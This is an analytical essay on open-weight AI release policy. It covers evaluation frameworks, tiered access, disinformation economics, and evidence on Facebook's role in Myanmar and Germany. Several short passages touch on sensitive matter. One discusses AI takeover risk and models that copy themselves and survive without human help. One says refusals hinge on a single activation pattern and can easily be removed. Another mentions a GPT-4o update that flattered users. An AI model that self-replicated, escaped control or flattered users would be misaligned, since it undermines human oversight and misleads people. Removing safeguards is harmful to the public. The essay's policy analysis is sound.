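OpenAI and Thinking Machines are unusual in having tested so much. For RAND, an American research organisation, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* assesses them against four criteria for what it calls proportional evaluation, which means testing that accounts for the particular risks of open weights and does not simply copy the practices used for closed models. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

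The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers attack the model by fine-tuning it and altering its weights, give auditors full access to its internals, compare it with existing tools, and test again after any important change to the model or the form of release. This is expensive, and a small laboratory may not have the staff, so the framework allows lighter checks for models well below the frontier. That is sensible for now, but "well below the frontier" is also a moving standard, and a model that trails the best by a year in 2028 may be more dangerous than anything available today.

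Governments have mostly left testing to the developers. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, recommended in 2024 that the government decide which models need tests before anyone publishes their weights. The current American programme of voluntary safety reviews apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

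### Tiers of openness

If tests show that a model is too dangerous for everyone to download, the developer still has choices other than secrecy. *Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, sets out several tiers:

- Most models would remain open for anyone to download.
- A model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer has checked. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already work this way.
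- Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use the model without getting its weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

The proposal leaves the thresholds to government safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Common thresholds matter because companies judge risk very differently. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. That same month, DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1, and *Beyond the Binary* reports that the new version outscored Opus 4 on a combined measure of general ability. That measure does not show whether R1 could help people make weapons, but a rule that applied to both companies would at least have required DeepSeek to check for that risk.

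A model released under the credentials tier could leak as LLaMA did, since LLaMA was also meant for researchers. The medical databases show that strict rules can limit leaks, but a stolen model may be useful to far more people than stolen patient records. The sandbox is therefore much safer for a severely dangerous model.

Z.AI and Concordia AI's framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer can publish a green model, whose risks remain acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. A yellow model needs staged or restricted access, and the developer suspends the release of a red one. The framework also sets lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because an ability that is tolerable in a monitored service may be too risky in a model running on a private computer.

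Z.AI says it followed such a path with GLM-5.3, which it released in August 2026. By its account, vetted security partners examined the model first, more users then got hosted access, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety tests. Z.AI is describing its own conduct, and its record is mixed. That month, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that an evaluation had found the company's previous model, GLM-5.2, only a few months behind the best closed models in ability but far behind them in safety.

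### Safety research outside the companies

Open weights might also reduce some of the largest risks from AI. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes this argument in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) about models that could help amateurs make biological weapons. But he also estimates that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19.

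The estimate is very rough. Greenblatt puts Covid-19 deaths at around 30 million and the added chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll would be 30,000 deaths a year, and a toll of 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.33%. Greenblatt thinks ordinary economic benefits would not justify the release on either figure.

Greenblatt weighs this against a later danger, that AI systems able to do all human intellectual work might escape human control. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, averaged across all outcomes. Open weights could lower that risk because researchers outside the companies can fine-tune the models, remove their refusals and study their internals. Open weights also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

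Some evidence supports the claim about research. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow trained refusals are by studying open weights. They found that a model's tendency to refuse depends largely on a single pattern in its internal activity and on the first few words of its answer. Developers need to know this to build better safeguards, but the finding also gave other people an easy way to remove refusals.

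It is much harder to say whether the benefit outweighs the deaths. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so open weights would offset a year's 100,000 deaths if they reduced the later danger by one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction, since open weights also help outsiders make AI more powerful. The argument depends almost entirely on how likely a person thinks a takeover is. Someone who puts the chance at 30% may find it convincing, but someone who thinks the chance is negligible would see little benefit to weigh against the deaths.

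Greenblatt does not campaign for or against publishing models at this level. That position would change once models could speed up progress in AI research by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help, because open weights would then probably add to the larger danger. Closed models may be approaching the first threshold. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its "High" tier for self-improvement in November 2026, and open-weight models tend to follow within months.

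Developers could get much of the research benefit without publishing a model's weights. Thinking Machines proposes letting vetted safety researchers examine a model's internals, and Greenblatt agrees that better access for such researchers would make open weights much less valuable. But a developer that chooses who may study its model can also turn away its critics, as social media platforms were accused of doing. An independent body could choose the researchers instead. Developers would then have less reason to publish the most dangerous models and could still publish weaker ones.

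## The case that the social media comparison misleads

Some writers doubt that the history of social media is a good guide to AI. Advocates of delay and advocates of open release both treat it as one, though they draw opposite lessons from it. One objection is that platforms never had as much power over opinion as their critics believed, so the usual account of their history is partly wrong. Another is that chatbots and social networks are such different products that even an accurate history of one is of little use for understanding the other.

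### Why platforms agreed with their critics

The journalist Joseph Bernstein argued in Harper's Magazine in 2021 that people had overestimated how much platforms influence opinion. Many journalists, academics and politicians had attributed the 2016 votes for Brexit and Donald Trump to false stories on Facebook. Bernstein calls the research field that grew out of this worry "Big Disinfo". In a passage that beSpacific reposted, he writes that its researchers view false stories much as doctors view cigarettes, assuming that anyone who consumes them will come to some harm.

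Mark Zuckerberg at first rejected the accusation against Facebook and later apologised. Bernstein thinks the company had no other option. Facebook earns its money by convincing advertisers that it can influence its users, so it could hardly claim that what people see there doesn't persuade them, and its harshest critics helped to advertise its product by insisting that it does.

The extracts in Techdirt's *Most Information About Disinformation Is Misinformation* trace this habit back to the 1950s. Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) alarmed Americans with its account of how advertisers used psychology to manipulate them, but Packard had relied on psychologists' claims about their own powers. The psychologists had reason to exaggerate because they were selling their services to businesses.

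Bernstein also suspects the motives of newspapers and universities. They had lost influence to the platforms and hoped to regain it as judges of what was true. Disinformation also gave them an explanation for votes they had failed to foresee. Bernstein cites studies that found small effects, and a 2018 review that criticised researchers for not agreeing on what "disinformation" means. Bernstein concludes that platforms are an important part of the picture but far from all of it.

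Facebook's incentive to admit its influence explains how an exaggerated belief in that influence could have survived, but it doesn't show that the belief was exaggerated. Facebook would have had the same incentive if its content really had changed millions of votes, and only studies of voters can settle whether it did.

Even if Bernstein is right about elections, much of the case against the platforms remains. In Myanmar, incitement could do terrible harm without changing most users' opinions, by reaching a few people already willing to attack their neighbours. Cambridge Analytica took people's data without their permission, which was wrong whether or not its advertising worked.

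### The same suspicion about AI companies

In 2023, the technology journalist Max Read applied Bernstein's argument to warnings that ChatGPT and Midjourney would flood the internet with misinformation. *What Facebook criticism can teach us about A.I. criticism* argues that such warnings suit the companies, because a business that wants customers and investors would rather hear that its product could end the world than that its effects will be slow, complicated and hard to predict.

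Read thinks a mistaken idea of Facebook's power diverted attention and money from reforms that might have worked. If people now accept that AI is inevitable and bound to transform society, they may forget that companies chose to sell it as chatbots and search engines, and that economic conditions influence what people do with it.

Read's example is Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that stopped accepting submissions in early 2023 after receiving a large number of AI-generated stories. People on TikTok and YouTube had been recommending submitting such stories as a way to get rich quickly. The magazine soon reopened, and its editor wrote that the real threat to its survival was Amazon's decision to end a Kindle subscription programme.

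The example matters for release decisions because developers' usual safeguards would not have helped. A request for a science fiction story looks harmless, so there is no reason for a chatbot to refuse it, and the magazine had to find its own defence.

Read's suspicion is a good reason to ask AI companies for evidence, and in some fields they have since supplied it, as Anthropic did with the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. A claim that a model can sway an election is harder to check. Read's rule of thumb that things change "slowly and stupidly" has also proved a poor guide to what AI can do, though it may still describe how institutions respond.

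### The cost of producing lies

Sayash Kapoor, who helped to design the marginal-risk procedure, and Arvind Narayanan, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton, had a more specific reason to doubt the warnings. In March 2023, just after Meta's LLaMA leaked, they considered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, whether a wave of disinformation would follow. *The LLaMA is out of the bag* argues that it probably would not, because the cost of producing lies never limited influence operations, a point they credit to the philosopher Seth Lazar. The difficult part is getting strangers to see and believe the lies, through accounts that the platforms don't close.

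Suppose an operation spends a share s of its budget on writing and the rest on distribution. If AI makes the writing free and changes nothing else, the same budget pays for 1/(1 − s) times as much activity. The operation grows by only 11% if writing takes 10% of the budget, but fivefold if writing takes 80%. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that s is small and that AI does little to reduce the other costs.

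They had some evidence. GPT-J, an open model only slightly less capable than LLaMA, had been public since 2021, but they knew of no documented case of anyone using such a model for disinformation or scams outside a research study. They could easily list cases of people using AI to save time or make money, such as students cheating and a news site publishing investment advice full of errors. If there were still no reports of malicious use some months after the leak, they said, that would be further reason to rethink the risk.

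They wrote that a low risk of disinformation was one argument for Meta publishing weights, but that criminals using open models to create malware for real attacks would be an argument against it. They did not conclude that Meta should publish them.

Later in 2023, AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* called watermarks and detectors for AI-generated text a solution to "a non-problem". Its criticism that the focus on disinformation drew attention away from more urgent harms, such as fake sexual images of real people, has held up well.

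Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a developer can prevent much of this misuse by changing the model. *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of a persuasive email, which a company could send to its customers or a criminal could send to victims. The text may be identical, so the model cannot distinguish the two uses. They would put most defences where the email arrives, such as in spam filters. If they are right, testing the model alone cannot show that it is safe to release, and delaying release until it passes such a test makes little sense for this kind of harm.

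### Whether AI also helps with distribution

Cost may matter more than Narayanan and Kapoor think. Schneier points out in *Political Disinformation and AI* that Russia tried to influence the US election in 2016, China joined in at the next national election, and Iran later did too. Cheaper propaganda makes such campaigns possible for more countries. The calculation above leaves out this effect because it describes an operation that already exists. Without generative AI, a government with few fluent English writers might not have started one.

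Others question whether AI leaves distribution unchanged. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) draws on accounts from people who make such propaganda and people who defend against it. It explicitly disputes explanations based on cost and distribution, including Kapoor and Narayanan's, and finds that the main risk comes from efficiency gains, such as reaching people in more languages and avoiding detection. For example, a propagandist who posts the same message from 500 accounts is easy to catch, but AI can word it differently each time.

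*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the company Two Six Technologies of accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, describes Russia and China doing something similar. They used AI to translate posts and make accounts behave more like people, not simply to flood the site. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that volume was never the main constraint, but it also suggests that AI can ease the main one, distribution. In The Conversation's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* (2026), a researcher warns that coordinated AI agents could run whole networks of accounts and adapt as they go. If AI made writing free and halved the cost of distribution, an operation that had spent 10% of its budget on writing and the rest on distribution could do about 2.2 times as much for the same money.

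A chatbot can also persuade its users directly. *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, February 2026) discusses research showing that a conversation with AI can change which candidate a voter prefers. *Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) adds that this doesn't require a psychological profile of the voter, since large amounts of plausible information can be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this in 2023, when they named personalised conversation as probably the biggest threat from language models.

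The distribution argument is weakest for a popular chatbot, which already has an audience. The argument offers some reassurance about people who download a model's weights, since they still have to find readers, but much less about the company that runs the chatbot or a government that pressures that company.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's current position

After the 2024 elections, Kapoor and Narayanan stood by their view in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In September 2025, they wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened, while the popularity of AI companions and the harm from flattering chatbots had surprised most observers. They also repeated their prediction that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own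 interests. The research on voters doesn't refute this, because switching candidates need not be against a voter's interests. But a chatbot no more persuasive than a good canvasser could still matter, since it can talk to millions of people at once.

They still cite social media, along with cars, as a technology whose social effects nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. From this they conclude that institutions should become more resilient, meaning better at responding to surprises.

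In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan extended the argument to more dangerous misuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* concedes that an attacker can do harm quickly, without the slow reorganisation that a business needs before it benefits from AI. It also accepts that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run. But because open-weight models are only months behind, Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into helping hospitals, schools and power grids defend themselves. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expected AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. Their case against relying on release restrictions therefore no longer depends on AI being weak.

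### How a chatbot differs from a platform

The other objection is that the products differ. A chatbot does not connect its users, so a false answer reaches one person and spreads only if that person passes it on, whereas a false social media post can reach a million people without further effort from its author.

Appel lists several other differences, including when moderation happens. A platform usually removes a harmful post after it has appeared, often because someone reported it. A chatbot's developer trains the model to refuse, so the harmful answer may never exist. This is a real advantage, but it makes moderation harder for outsiders to see, because people who would notice a missing post may not realise that a model has softened its answer.

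Chatbots also serve more purposes than social networks. People use a social network mainly to communicate, but they use a chatbot to write, calculate and program as well. Withholding a chatbot therefore deprives people of more, and its possible harms are more varied. Nothing in Facebook's history is comparable to a model that helps its users find security flaws.

Appel nevertheless concludes that, for regulation, these are mostly "differences in degree, and not differences in kind". Appel therefore wants AI companies to copy the better practices of social media regulation, such as independent audits and reliable access for researchers, and to avoid the platforms' neglect of users outside the United States. Otherwise, Appel warns, AI companies could end up promoting violence in conflict regions.

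The comparison with social media is convincing for moderation. An AI company with no Burmese speakers will struggle to check its model's answers in Burmese, just as Facebook struggled to check posts. But the model's answers do not spread from user to user as posts do, which is a difference in kind.

### Who pays for the harm

Appel mentions legal liability as another possible difference. In the United States, much of that difference comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the user, but Section 230 generally prevents a court from treating Facebook as the publisher of the post. The law has exceptions, including one for federal crimes.

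If a chatbot makes up the accusation, its developer has a much weaker claim to this protection. Section 230 counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as a provider of it. The developer could reply that the user's prompt led to the answer, and a court would have to decide how much each contributed. Even if Section 230 didn't protect the developer, the victim would have to prove that the developer had broken a law, such as the law on defamation or defective products.

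Liability gives developers a financial reason to test a product before releasing it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's main essay, explains that markets can reward safety in aviation because people can trace the harm and know who is liable. With social media, people can do neither. Chatbots fall somewhere between the two. A family whose child was harmed by a chatbot's advice may have a transcript of every conversation, but nobody can trace a general loss of trust in elections to one model.

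An AI company has a stronger incentive than Facebook had to avoid harming its own users. Companies still launched the chatbots that later led to wrongful-death suits, perhaps because nobody knew whether such suits could succeed.

### Changes since 2024

Parts of Appel's comparison are out of date. It describes generative AI as waiting for a prompt, but agents now carry out long tasks without a prompt for each step. RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026) discusses Moltbook, a site where AI agents post. People still set the agents' goals, and RMIT quotes the researcher Esteban Ponce de León, who warns that people can use the agents as a "deniability shield" when spreading scams or disinformation. Appel's comparison also says that the leading companies lean towards subscriptions, but ChatGPT now carries some advertising.

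A developer can make such changes long after deciding to release a model. It could launch a chatbot as a subscription service, pass every test, and add advertising two years later without altering the model's weights. Reviewers who had dismissed the comparison with Facebook because the chatbot carried no advertising would then have to reconsider. A release review should therefore record which product features its conclusions relied on, and the developer should repeat the review if one of them changes.

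### Three products compared

The comparison with social media holds better for some products than for others. The table covers the features people most often blame for the harm platforms did, the company's power to respond, and the likely position under US law.

| | Hosted chatbot | Downloadable weights | Image generator built into a social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it spread content to other people? | Rarely, unless it acts as an agent | No, the user needs another channel | Yes, through posts and replies |
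| Does software choose content to hold attention? | Sometimes, if the developer trains on user ratings | Not unless someone builds that into a product | Yes, the network's recommender system does |
| Does the company profit from attention? | Increasingly, through advertising | Not from private use | Yes |
| Can the company see and stop misuse? | Yes, within its own service | No | Yes, both in the generator and on the network |
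| Who counts as the creator under Section 230? | Probably the developer, at least in part | Mainly the person who runs the model | Probably the company, at least in part |

For a hosted chatbot, the most relevant part of social media's history is what happened when platforms competed for attention. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users was a version of the same mistake. The platforms' failure to hire people who understood local languages is also relevant. The history of viral posts matters much less, because most chatbot answers are never shared outside the conversation.

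Downloadable weights have almost none of the features in the table. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* observes that people can spread malicious AI-generated content through existing channels. The developer of an open-weight model is therefore more like a supplier of printing presses than like Facebook. Facebook's expansion is a poor guide to whether to publish the weights, and an estimate of marginal risk is a better one. That estimate should still account for the platforms where the output will appear, since false posts are likely to stay up longer in languages that few moderators read.

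The social media comparison fits best for an image generator inside a social network. A user can make a fake picture of someone and post it under that person's photograph within a minute, as people did with sexualised images from Grok on X. The argument that distribution is the hard part fails here, because the same company supplies both the picture and the audience. But that company has more ways to prevent the harm than the developer of either of the other products. It could at first show each picture only to the user who requested it, measure how often people try to make sexual images of real people, and allow public posting only if its filters stop nearly all of those attempts.

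## What the evidence shows about Facebook and ethnic violence

Myanmar is the gravest case people cite when they draw lessons from the history of social media. Those who blame Facebook for the violence there may mean that it turned ordinary people against the Rohingya, that it helped the army that attacked them, or that the company ignored warnings. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an army can use a platform for propaganda without changing many minds, and a company can ignore warnings about a danger that would have been just as great without its platform.

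### How Myanmar came online

Hardly anyone in Myanmar used the internet during five decades of military rule. *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant* (Samet, Arriola and Matanock, 2025) puts the share of people online at 0.25% in 2010 and more than 25% by 2016. Access became affordable in 2014, when two foreign phone companies entered the market. *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (Rio, 2020) reports that a SIM card that cost $200 early that year soon cost about $1.50. Smartphones came with the Facebook app already installed, and shops set it up for a small fee. People booked bus tickets and doctor's appointments through Facebook, and about 95% of internet users were on it.

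Many people in Myanmar benefited from getting online. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* quotes a tea farmer who sold cheaply to brokers until an app showed him what they charged in the city. But people had long relied on rumour because the army controlled the news, and most had no experience of judging what they saw online.

In 2016 Myanmar's largest phone company, MPT, launched Free Basics, a Facebook programme that let people use a stripped-down version of Facebook, and little else, without data charges. By Kissane's figures, monthly Facebook users rose from just over 7 million in 2015 to at least 15 million in 2017.

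Free Basics is the closest thing in this history to a release decision, because Facebook chose to widen access in a country where it had already received reports of violence. It is hard to say how many users the programme added, because cheap SIM cards and new phone masts were bringing people online at the same time, and their phones came with Facebook. Without Free Basics, the platform might have grown more slowly, but it would still have been present in the country.

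### Warnings from 2012 onwards

In May 2012, the alleged rape and murder of a Buddhist woman set off violence between Buddhists and Rohingya in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. Over the next two years, deadly clashes between Buddhists and Muslims broke out in several other towns. Nationalist monks formed Ma Ba Tha, an organisation that presented Muslims as a threat to Buddhism and reportedly gained more than 100,000 members. One of its leaders, Wirathu, had preached and written books for years, but he told BuzzFeed that not many people would have known his opinions without the internet.

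Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) documents repeated warnings to Facebook between 2012 and 2017. Activists travelled to the company's California headquarters several times and warned the company that it risked contributing to a genocide. In July 2014, a viral post falsely accused two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist girl in Mandalay, Myanmar. Deadly riots followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook to stop them.

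Facebook's response was weak. In mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for all of Myanmar, based in Dublin. Kissane puts the number at four by the end of 2015, or about one for every 1.8 million users. Facebook got local groups to help translate its rules into Burmese. It also supported a peace campaign by releasing stickers that people could put on hateful posts as a protest. An activist who had promoted the campaign told Amnesty that Facebook's software counted the stickers as a sign of enjoyment and showed the posts to more people.

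Kissane also cites a book by *New York Times* reporters Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, who found that nobody at Facebook was responsible for assessing the politics of the countries it was expanding into. Nobody even kept track of whether the company had moderators who spoke the local language.

### The attacks on the Rohingya

In October 2016 a Rohingya armed group killed nine border officers and four soldiers. The army responded with what it called clearance operations, which drove about 87,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. On 25 August 2017 the group attacked about 30 security posts, and the army began a much larger operation. Soldiers killed thousands of Rohingya, raped women and girls, and destroyed all or part of about 392 villages. About 700,000 people fled, over 80% of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine.

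In September, while this was going on, two rumours spread across the country on Facebook Messenger. Buddhists heard that Muslims would launch a jihad on the 11th, and Muslims heard that Buddhist nationalists would attack them on the same day. Rio reports that local organisations believe the army was behind both rumours.

In its main report, published in 2018, the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar called the role of social media "significant" but did not settle how far posts had led to violence. One Facebook post described a human rights defender as a traitor for supposedly cooperating with the mission. People shared it more than 1,000 times, and some commenters called for him to be killed. The mission repeatedly reported the post to Facebook and found the company's response "slow and ineffective". In 2016, a popular weather forecaster posted that Myanmar did not tolerate invaders. That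 post drew 47,000 reactions and was still online when the mission published its report.

In 2018 Facebook banned the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, removed dozens of pages connected with the army, and admitted its failings.

### How the army used Facebook

The UN also set up the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar to collect evidence for the courts. In 2024 the Mechanism published *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook*, an analysis of 43 pages that Facebook had removed in August 2018. It covers what these pages posted between July and December 2017, starting 55 days before the attacks of 25 August.

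Facebook had removed six of the pages over human rights violations and the other 37 for misrepresenting who ran them. The investigators found that all 43 belonged to a single network with clear ties to the army. Many shared administrators or editors, and different pages often posted from the same internet addresses. The same material often appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes. Some of the army's covert pages looked like entertainment, and Rio cites a *New York Times* investigation that found pages mixing propaganda with celebrity gossip and beauty tips.

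The network posted more than 10,000 items of hate speech on 36 of its pages in those six months, according to Solomon (2026) in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* That is more than 50 a day. The commander's office had a page with about 2.9 million followers. Facebook had roughly 18 million users in Myanmar in August 2017, so this page may have reached about a sixth of them directly, although some followers may have lived abroad.

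The army and Ma Ba Tha used the platform to silence critics as well as to spread propaganda. Rio describes how their supporters watched what critics posted, published their addresses, threatened them in private messages and reported their accounts in large numbers to get Facebook to ban them. By frightening critics into silence, they could make support for the army look more widespread than it was.

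These pages became evidence in a case that The Gambia brought against Myanmar in 2019 at the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. The case drew on the investigators' analysis. On 19 November 2026 the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had found a state responsible for this crime. A spokeswoman for Myanmar's president called the ruling unfair (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'*, 2026).

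To find genocide, the court had to establish that Myanmar intended to destroy the Rohingya, at least in part. It treated the army's hate speech, including its coordinated use of Facebook, as circumstantial evidence of that intent. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) lists the other grounds, including discriminatory laws, sexual violence, and the burning of Rohingya villages while soldiers left neighbouring ones untouched. The court also said that the hate campaign and the laws had together created an atmosphere conducive to the violence.

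The Gambia also argued that the posts themselves were direct and public incitement to genocide, a separate crime. The court rejected this by 14 votes to one. It accepted that the posts encouraged hatred and violence, but was not satisfied that they directly called for genocide or that their writers had the specific intent to destroy the Rohingya. It made no finding about Facebook's conduct because it has no jurisdiction over companies.

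There is therefore very good evidence that the perpetrators used Facebook. The investigators traced the pages to the army through technical records, and a court relied on the campaign after a seven-year case. It is much less clear how much the army needed Facebook. Samet and colleagues point out that the army ran similar campaigns against the Rohingya in 1978 and in 1991–92, before social media, and that religious groups and other media also spread the hatred in 2017. Facebook gave the army a cheaper, faster way to reach people and to see which messages worked. This probably made its propaganda more effective, but nobody has shown that the army would have held back without it.

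### The case against the recommender system

Amnesty argues that Facebook's recommender system actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya because inflammatory posts held attention well. This is a more serious charge than providing a service that some people misuse, as a telephone company does, which people rarely blame for its customers' crimes.

Amnesty relies partly on the Facebook Papers, internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. Company research from 2016 concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. In August 2019 an employee wrote of compelling evidence that features such as virality and recommendations were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform. A July 2019 document estimated that the company acted against only about 2% of the hate speech there. If that was right, hiring more moderators would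 have left most of the hate speech up, while changing the recommender system might have reduced how many people saw it.

These documents are damaging because the company's own staff wrote them and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The 2016 research also shows that some employees understood the problem before the worst violence. However, these passages describe Facebook in general, and two of the three date from after 2017. They make it likely that the system amplified hatred in Myanmar, but they do not show by how much. The activist's account of the stickers is specifically about Myanmar, but it is one person's explanation of software that outsiders could not inspect.

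Measuring amplification requires knowing how many people saw each hateful post because Facebook recommended it and how many would have seen it in a plain list of posts from friends. Facebook has those records. When Amnesty asked what Facebook had done before 2017 to stop its systems from amplifying hatred, the company replied that it could not discuss that period because of litigation.

### Did Facebook change attitudes?

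The most familiar claim, that Facebook turned ordinary people against the Rohingya, has the least evidence behind it. Some anecdotes support it. Kissane retells one in which a Yangon taxi driver who had just joined Facebook told a journalist in 2013 that it had taught him about "all the bad things the Bengalis had been doing" ("Bengalis" is a common slur for the Rohingya). But the driver may already have disliked the Rohingya, or might have heard the same stories in a temple or a tea shop.

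Samet and colleagues tested the claim with a 2018 survey. They asked a nationally representative sample of 4,280 people whether it was acceptable to work with, live near or marry someone of a different ethnicity or religion. Intolerance was high overall, but Facebook users were less intolerant than non-users. Among internet users, those who used Facebook more often were no more intolerant than the rest.

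The survey finding that Facebook users were more tolerant than non-users is good evidence against the idea that hatred was mainly an online phenomenon. It doesn't rule out that Facebook made its users less tolerant, because they were also younger, more urban and better educated, and such people tend to be more tolerant. Suppose that without Facebook, 40% of the people who joined it would have objected to a neighbour of another religion, compared with 60% of everyone else. If using Facebook raised the first figure to 50%, users would still have looked more tolerant than non-users, even though the platform had made one in ten of them intolerant. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish this from Facebook having no effect.

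The questions also covered ethnic and religious differences in general, so someone could happily work with a Christian colleague and still support driving out the Rohingya. Rio reports that public opinion in 2017 overwhelmingly favoured the army and its use of force, and attributes this to years of stories on Facebook. That may be right, but the same stories were circulating offline, so the campaign's popularity doesn't show where people's opinions came from.

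### Comparing areas with and without coverage

*When Facebook Is the Internet* (Tähtinen, 2024) compares areas of Myanmar with and without mobile phone coverage. It uses coverage as a stand-in for access to Facebook, since most people in Myanmar went online by phone and mainly through the Facebook app. If Facebook caused ethnic conflict, there should have been more of it in areas with coverage than in similar areas without.

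In general, Tähtinen found no link between coverage and either the likelihood or the intensity of conflict. The exception was the region of the Rohingya crisis, where Facebook was associated with a slightly higher probability of conflict, though Tähtinen describes this evidence as only suggestive. A 2021 version of the study had found that Facebook reduced conflict on average but might have escalated it where ethnic tensions were especially high.

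An important limitation of this method is that it can only detect effects that differ from one area to another. Suppose propaganda on Facebook convinced people in the big cities that the army should attack, which encouraged the generals to do so. If the chance of an attack rose from 5% to 10% in every area, with or without coverage, the comparison would find no effect, although Facebook had doubled the risk. And if soldiers who had used Facebook at their barracks burned a village that had no signal, the comparison would not attribute the attack to Facebook. The study is more informative about violence between neighbours, because they live in the area where the violence happens.

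Six weeks after the army seized power in 2021, it ordered phone companies to block mobile data across the country. Fertig's *Technology of liberation or control?* compares townships where many people had relied on mobile internet with townships where few had. For every additional 10,000 people who had been connected, the shutdown reduced protests by a further 8–9% in the following weeks, but it had no corresponding effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians. Apparently protesters needed the internet to organise but armed groups did not. This fits the view that the army could have carried out its 2017 operations without Facebook, though a shutdown of a few weeks could not undo any effect that years of propaganda had already had on people's opinions.

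### Attacks on refugees in Germany

The best statistical evidence that Facebook can contribute to violence comes from Germany, where more than a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2019), Müller and Schwarz studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents, ranging from graffiti to arson and assault, in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks.

"Fanning the Flames of Hate" measured each German municipality's exposure to hatred of refugees by counting how many of its residents were active on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. The number of posts about refugees on that page varied from 2 to 259 a week. In weeks with many such posts, attacks on refugees rose more in municipalities with high exposure than in others.

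By itself, this could mean that people in some towns disliked refugees more and reacted more strongly to the same news. Müller and Schwarz therefore examined periods when people could not get onto Facebook. The site had major outages in nine of the 111 weeks, and local internet service failed hundreds of times. These disruptions had technical causes and did not change people's attitudes toward refugees. The link between posts and attacks disappeared during the outages.

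Several other checks support the same conclusion. Posts on the AfD page about other subjects, such as the European Union, did not predict attacks on refugees. The link was weaker when big news stories such as the European football championship distracted people. It also held when Müller and Schwarz measured general Facebook use by counting local fans of Nutella, a chocolate spread popular with all kinds of Germans.

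The evidence from local internet failures is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, because attacks were rare. There was about one for every 150 municipality-weeks (one municipality observed for one week), so even 300 week-long failures would coincide with only about two attacks. Müller and Schwarz think social media helped to spread hostility that had other causes and pushed some people to act on it, but they say it did not create the hatred "out of thin air".

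If hateful posts on social media contribute to violence, removing them should reduce attacks. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in January 2018, made it possible to test this. Under the law, platforms with more than two million users in Germany faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful content within 24 hours of a complaint.

*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Schwarz, Jiménez Durán and Müller, 2022) first examines 484,592 tweets containing the German word for "refugee". It measures their toxicity with Google software, which gives "I don't like refugees" a score of 0.41 and "Refugees are trash" a score of 0.8. After the law took effect, tweets by followers of the AfD became less toxic relative to tweets by followers of other parties.

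After the law, the number of anti-refugee incidents fell by a further 0.8 percentage points in towns with one standard deviation (a common measure of how much towns differ) more AfD followers per person. It fell by another 0.5 points where those followers also posted one standard deviation more. Thefts and drug offences did not fall in the same way, so the result does not reflect a general drop in crime.

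These effects are modest, and they measure differences between towns rather than the total number of attacks the law prevented. Attacks had peaked in early 2016, well before the law, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. But Schwarz and colleagues show that attacks followed the same trend in towns with many and few AfD followers until the law passed. The two halves of the study concern different platforms because Facebook did not let researchers collect private users' posts. Still, the study suggests that moderation can reduce violence even after a platform has become part of daily life, which weakens the argument that only an early intervention could have worked.

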